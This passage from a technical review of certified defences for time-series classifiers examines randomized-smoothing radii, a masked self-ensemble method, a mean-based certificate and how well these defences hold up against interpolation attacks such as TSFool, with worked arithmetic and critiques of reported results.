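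In practice, the defender has to estimate the probabilities. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, the true probability could be slightly below 0.9. A defender who accepts a 0.1% risk of error would use about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.56. Each prediction also takes 1,000 runs of the network.

A z-normalised series with 96 values has an ℓ2 norm of √96, or 9.8, so a radius of 0.64 is about 6.5% of the norm. This allows a change of 0.065 per measurement if the change is spread evenly. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 permits an ℓ2 change of up to 0.98 on such a series. Certifying a radius of 0.98 with the same noise would require 97.5% of the noisy copies to get the same label.

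Even a small shift in time can exceed the radius. The one-step shift of a spike in the DTW example had an ℓ2 size of 1.41, more than twice the radius. Smooth curves have the same problem. Take a z-normalised sine wave with two full cycles in 96 time steps. Shifting it by one step changes it by

2 · sin(2π/96) · √96 = 1.28,

exactly twice the radius to two decimal places. The classifier may still label the shifted series correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

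The method needs only labels, so in principle it can handle complicated preprocessing. Long recordings are harder. The collimator network accepts up to 630 time steps in each of two channels, so moving every value by the full 0.12 would be an ℓ2 change of 0.12 × √1,260, or 4.3, nearly seven times the radius in the example. Fink and colleagues measured robustness only with attacks, partly because the division in z-normalisation is difficult for other certification tools.

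### Several masks for one network

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, tried to enlarge the certified radius by making the votes on noisy copies of a series more consistent. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks does this but requires five times as much training. Their method gets five outputs from one network by hiding different parts of the series each time.

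During training, a random mask sets about 10% of the noisy series' time steps to zero. To classify a new series, the method applies five fixed masks to each noisy copy, averages the outputs and counts the result as one vote. The masks must stay fixed because the proof requires the same input to always produce the same output.

If the outputs under different masks have correlation ζ, averaging m of them multiplies their variance by (1 + ζ(m − 1))/m. For five masks and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 0.6. With less variance, fewer noisy copies cross the boundary by chance, which raises p_A and the radius.

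The table gives the average certified radius for the convolutional network InceptionTime with σ = 0.4, and its accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | One network | Five networks | One network, five masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.532 (58.5%) |
| CricketX | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.862 (84.4%) |
| CBF | 0.979 (100.0%) | 0.981 (100.0%) | 0.978 (99.9%) |
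| SyntheticControl | 0.902 (99.7%) | 0.912 (99.7%) | 0.808 (84.0%) |

The masks more than doubled the radius on ChlorineConcentration, where ordinary smoothing did badly, and made no real difference on CBF. On SyntheticControl they reduced both the radius and the accuracy. They also tended to lower the accuracy of LSTM-FCN, a partly recurrent network. Dong and colleagues explain that a missing value can disrupt a recurrent network, while a convolutional network can use the neighbouring values.

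The average radius can be misleading because it apparently leaves out misclassified series. With σ = 0.1, the highest average in the results is 0.248, on CBF, where every series was classified correctly. InceptionTime averaged 0.230 on CricketX with 82.3% accuracy. If misclassified series had counted as zero, that average should have been no more than about 0.204 (82.3% of 0.248).

A poor classifier can therefore have a large average radius. With σ = 1.6, radii on ChlorineConcentration were around 3, but accuracy was between 53.7% and 55.1% for every network and method. The networks were probably giving most series the same label. A classifier that always returns one label has an unlimited radius, even though it can't tell the classes apart.

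Dong and colleagues also attacked the networks with PGD under an ℓ2 budget. On ChlorineConcentration, a budget of 0.25 fooled the unprotected network on 98% of the series. Smoothing reduced this to 55%. With five networks it was 35%, and with five masks 24%. With a budget of 1.0, the attack still succeeded on 84% of the series despite the masks. On CricketX with the same budget, ordinary smoothing reduced the success rate from 67% to 32%, and the masks gave no further benefit, at 33%.

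The 24% is lower than the masked network's 41.5% error without an attack, so these rates must exclude series that it mislabelled before the attack. If they cover all the series it originally labelled correctly, the network labelled about 44% of all series correctly under the weakest attack and about 9% under the strongest.

### A certificate for the mean

Belkhouja and Doppa also use noisy copies to derive a certificate, but state it in terms of a series' mean. Their algorithm classifies one set of copies with zero-mean noise and another with noise that has a chosen mean in each channel. If the two sets have different majority labels, it does not certify the series. Otherwise it calculates a bound δ from the two largest label probabilities. On WISDM, the bound was at least 1 for about 28% of the test series.

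Under the theorem, the majority label stays the same if the mean of the noise shifts by at most δ in each channel. This is equivalent to raising or lowering a whole channel by a constant. Belkhouja and Doppa interpret the theorem much more broadly, as a guarantee for every series whose mean is within δ of the original's.

The broader claim can't be right. Most UCR series are z-normalised, so their mean is zero. If series with the same mean were guaranteed the same label, a classifier with one certified series in such a dataset would have to give every other series that label too. The narrower guarantee has little value for a classifier that z-normalises its input, as the one at CERN does, because normalisation already removes a constant shift.

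### Interpolation attacks

The main experiments on RO-TS, TSA-STAT, the self-ensemble and the collimator network use mostly gradient attacks and random noise, and none includes an attack that interpolates between two series. Wang and colleagues used interpolated series for retraining and tested four anomaly detectors on them, but neither experiment shows how well robust training or smoothing would defend against TSFool.

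A valid ℓ2 certificate covers every attack, including interpolation, as long as the ℓ2 size of the change stays within the certified radius. TSFool's changes may often exceed it. On ECG200, TSFool's average perturbation ratio was about a third of FGSM's, and FGSM moved each measurement by 0.3. If the ratio is based on absolute changes, TSFool moved each measurement by about 0.095 on average. Its average ℓ2 change would then be at least 0.93, compared with a radius of 0.64.

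Certificates also restrict which pairs TSFool can use. The regions certified for two different labels can't overlap. If the target and the vulnerable sample each have a certified radius of 0.64, they must be at least 1.28 apart, and the attack has to move the target by more than 0.64.

Around a vulnerable sample, a certificate only guarantees that the classifier's wrong label won't change. Strong smoothing can also create more errors for TSFool to exploit. On ChlorineConcentration, InceptionTime's accuracy fell from 82.1% with σ = 0.1 to 59.5% with σ = 0.4.

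A test of these defences should let TSFool choose new pairs after the defender has retrained or smoothed the classifier. The changed classifier may label the old vulnerable samples correctly, while other series may have become vulnerable. Reusing series made against the original network would make the defence look stronger than it is.
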